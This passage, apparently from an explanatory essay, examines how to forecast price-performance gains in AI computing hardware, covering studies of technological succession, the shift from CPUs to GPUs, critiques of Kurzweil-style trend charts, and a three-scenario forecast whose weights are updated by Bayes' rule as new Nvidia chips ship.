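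In MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, Singh summarizes the practical lesson as "Technologies that improve faster win the market." The researchers had founded a company to build on the method, so they stood to benefit from a simple rule. But a technology that improves quickly from far behind can take decades to catch up, and its backers may run out of money first.

Tracking the surrounding market doesn't necessarily improve forecasts either. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 204 performance measures of electronic components, using 1.74 million product records from two distributors. They first forecast advances from the history of the best products alone. Adding twenty measures of the surrounding market, including competition between manufacturers, didn't improve the forecasts. The records lacked prices and sales,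 which might have been more informative.

Their other main result is a warning against extrapolating from a breakthrough. For 29 of the measures, they examined three-year windows that began with a substantial advance and found that the first year supplied, on average, 79% of the total logarithmic gain. Each of the next two years contributed about an eighth as much as the first. Choosing windows that begin with a jump guarantees some of this imbalance, but a forecaster who notices a new chip because of its impressive debut is making the same selection. Estimating the challenger's rate of improvement requires data from later generations, because the debut shows only the size of the initial jump.

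### From CPUs to accelerators

AI has already been through one such succession. Researchers once trained models on CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. GPUs had improved for years because people wanted better graphics in games, and in 2012 a team at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that easily beat its competitors. Google later designed the TPU specifically for AI. According to Epoch AI, researchers trained most, if not all, of the largest models in the five years before 2022 on GPUs and similar specialised chips.

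A forecaster following the price or power use of a single chip would have missed this. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* compares Nvidia's B300 with leading Intel and AMD processors from 2025 and finds that the B300 uses 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power and costs almost five times as much. It is the better buy only for work it does more than about five times as fast. AI training, with its huge blocks of identical multiplications, easily exceeds that threshold, but much ordinary software doesn't. The crossing date therefore depends on the workload, and for some workloads the crossing hasn't happened.

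The switch also helped to keep the broader trend going. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly when they include new types of chip and cloud computing in the measure. In their figures, these new approaches postponed the slowdown in general computing until after the mid-2010s, about a decade after single processors lost their old pace.

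### Does a new paradigm always take over?

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil reads this history more confidently. In his account, whenever one way of building computers reaches its limits, another replaces it and price-performance keeps rising, from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends his chart to 2023 and describes the trend as essentially unabated since 1900. It therefore argues that the usual doubling times of two to three years are poor guides to the future.

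Computing has survived the end of several technologies, which is some evidence that it will do so again. A forecast in which progress stops when the current technology is exhausted would have been wrong every time. But a chart of the best machines of each era shows only the successions that worked. IBM spent more than a decade on computers built from superconducting switches, then abandoned the main project in 1983, so those computers don't appear on the chart. The chart also doesn't show cases where the replacement is late. Flash memory is much faster than hard disks but still hasn't replaced them for bulk storage, although progress in disks slowed years ago.

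The chart is also too coarse to test the claim that matters to a hardware buyer. It spans at least twelve orders of magnitude, so a tenfold shortfall, almost six years of progress at 49% a year, would move a point by less than a twelfth of the chart's height. The choice of hardware to plot matters even more. The post's new point is a $270 gaming card, AMD's RX 7600, which does 21.4 trillion FP32 operations per second. An H100 at its 2023 price did about one thirty-fifth as much FP32 arithmetic per dollar, a difference of about nine years of growth. Sood and colleagues similarly complain that people state Moore's law so loosely that almost any straight line on a logarithmic chart can seem to confirm it.

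History therefore gives good grounds for expecting some progress after a break, but much weaker grounds for expecting a successor to arrive on time and restore the old rate.

### A forecast with three scenarios

Until a break is clear, the forecaster can combine several possible trends in a mixture, giving each an explicit weight. The version here has three:

| Scenario | Weight | Drift | Yearly growth | Median five-year gain |
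|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 60% | 0.40 | 49% | 7.4 |
| Slowdown | 25% | 0.20 | 22% | 2.7 |
| Successor | 15% | 0.60 | 82% | 20 |

The slowdown halves the drift, as happened with single processors after 2003. The successor grows at close to the rate Nordhaus gives for the years after 1980.

The weights are judgements, based initially on how often the pace of progress in computing has changed. Figures from Nordhaus and from Coyle and Hampton show changes around 1960, around 1980 and in the mid-2010s. Three changes in about eighty years imply a 17% chance of one in any five-year period. Accelerators face a higher risk because number formats have few bits left to cut and memory takes a growing share of costs, so the mixture assigns a 40% probability to a change. Most of that 40% goes to the slowdown, because its causes are already visible and nobody can yet name the successor.

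Within each scenario, the calculation uses a volatility of 0.32 and includes the uncertainty from estimating drift with nine years of data. It leaves out correlation between years and treats the volatility as known.

| Forecast | Median gain | 90% interval | Chance of less than doubling | Chance of at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trend | 7.4 | 1.7 to 33 | 7% | 37% |
| Three scenarios | 6.7 | 1.1 to 40 | 14% | 36% |

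The mixture hardly changes the median or the chance of a tenfold gain, but it doubles the risk that price-performance fails to double. That increase matters to a company that needs cheaper computation to survive, and it can't be seen from the median.

The interval is still narrower than the fully corrected one of 0.8 to 66. The wider interval is safer to publish because Farmer and Lafond tuned its method to real forecast errors, including those caused by breaks. Adding the scenarios to it would count some breaks twice. The mixture is better for showing where the risk comes from and for updating the forecast as data on new chips arrive.

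The successor scenario optimistically assumes faster growth from the first day. If a successor arrived after three years, the median gain would be about 11-fold instead of 20-fold.

### Updating the weights

When a new generation ships in volume, the forecaster compares its gain with what each scenario predicted. If h is the time in years since the forecast began, then for each scenario

z = (actual log gain − drift × h) / √(K²h + K²h²/9)

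new weight ∝ original weight × e^(−z²/2)

The last step is to scale the three results so they add up to 100%. This is Bayes' rule, with a likelihood that falls as a scenario's prediction gets further from the outcome.

Starting from the GB300 in mid-2025, these would be the weights for the best Nvidia chip of mid-2027:

| Gain over the GB300 | Continuation | Slowdown | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
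| None | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| 1.5-fold | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| 2.2-fold | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| Fourfold | 63% | 7% | 29% |

One generation is rarely enough to determine which scenario is correct. A 1.5-fold gain is almost exactly what the slowdown scenario predicts, but continuation is still the most likely scenario because it started with a higher weight and a gain that small is not unusual under the old trend.

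When the next generation arrives, the forecaster should update the original weights using the total gain and total time since mid-2025. Multiplying the updates from separate generations would treat the gains as independent, but they share the same uncertain drift. If a second 1.5-fold gain followed in 2029, the total would be 2.25-fold over four years, and the weights would be 57% for continuation, 40% for slowdown and 3% for a successor.

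If no chip better than the GB300 had shipped by mid-2028, that would also be evidence, and the slowdown's weight would rise to 60%. That weight would be slightly too high if a large improvement were only weeks away, so a credible shipping date is a reason to wait before acting on the new weight.

Because prices alone change the weights so slowly, the forecaster should also use evidence about causes, such as whether Nvidia's competitors have stalled too. The forecaster should decide in advance how much each kind of evidence would change the odds, because after a disappointing launch it is easy to find reasons for what one already believes. Once the slowdown clearly has the most weight, the forecaster can replace the fixed drift of 0.20 with the shrinkage estimate, which is updated with each new year of data.
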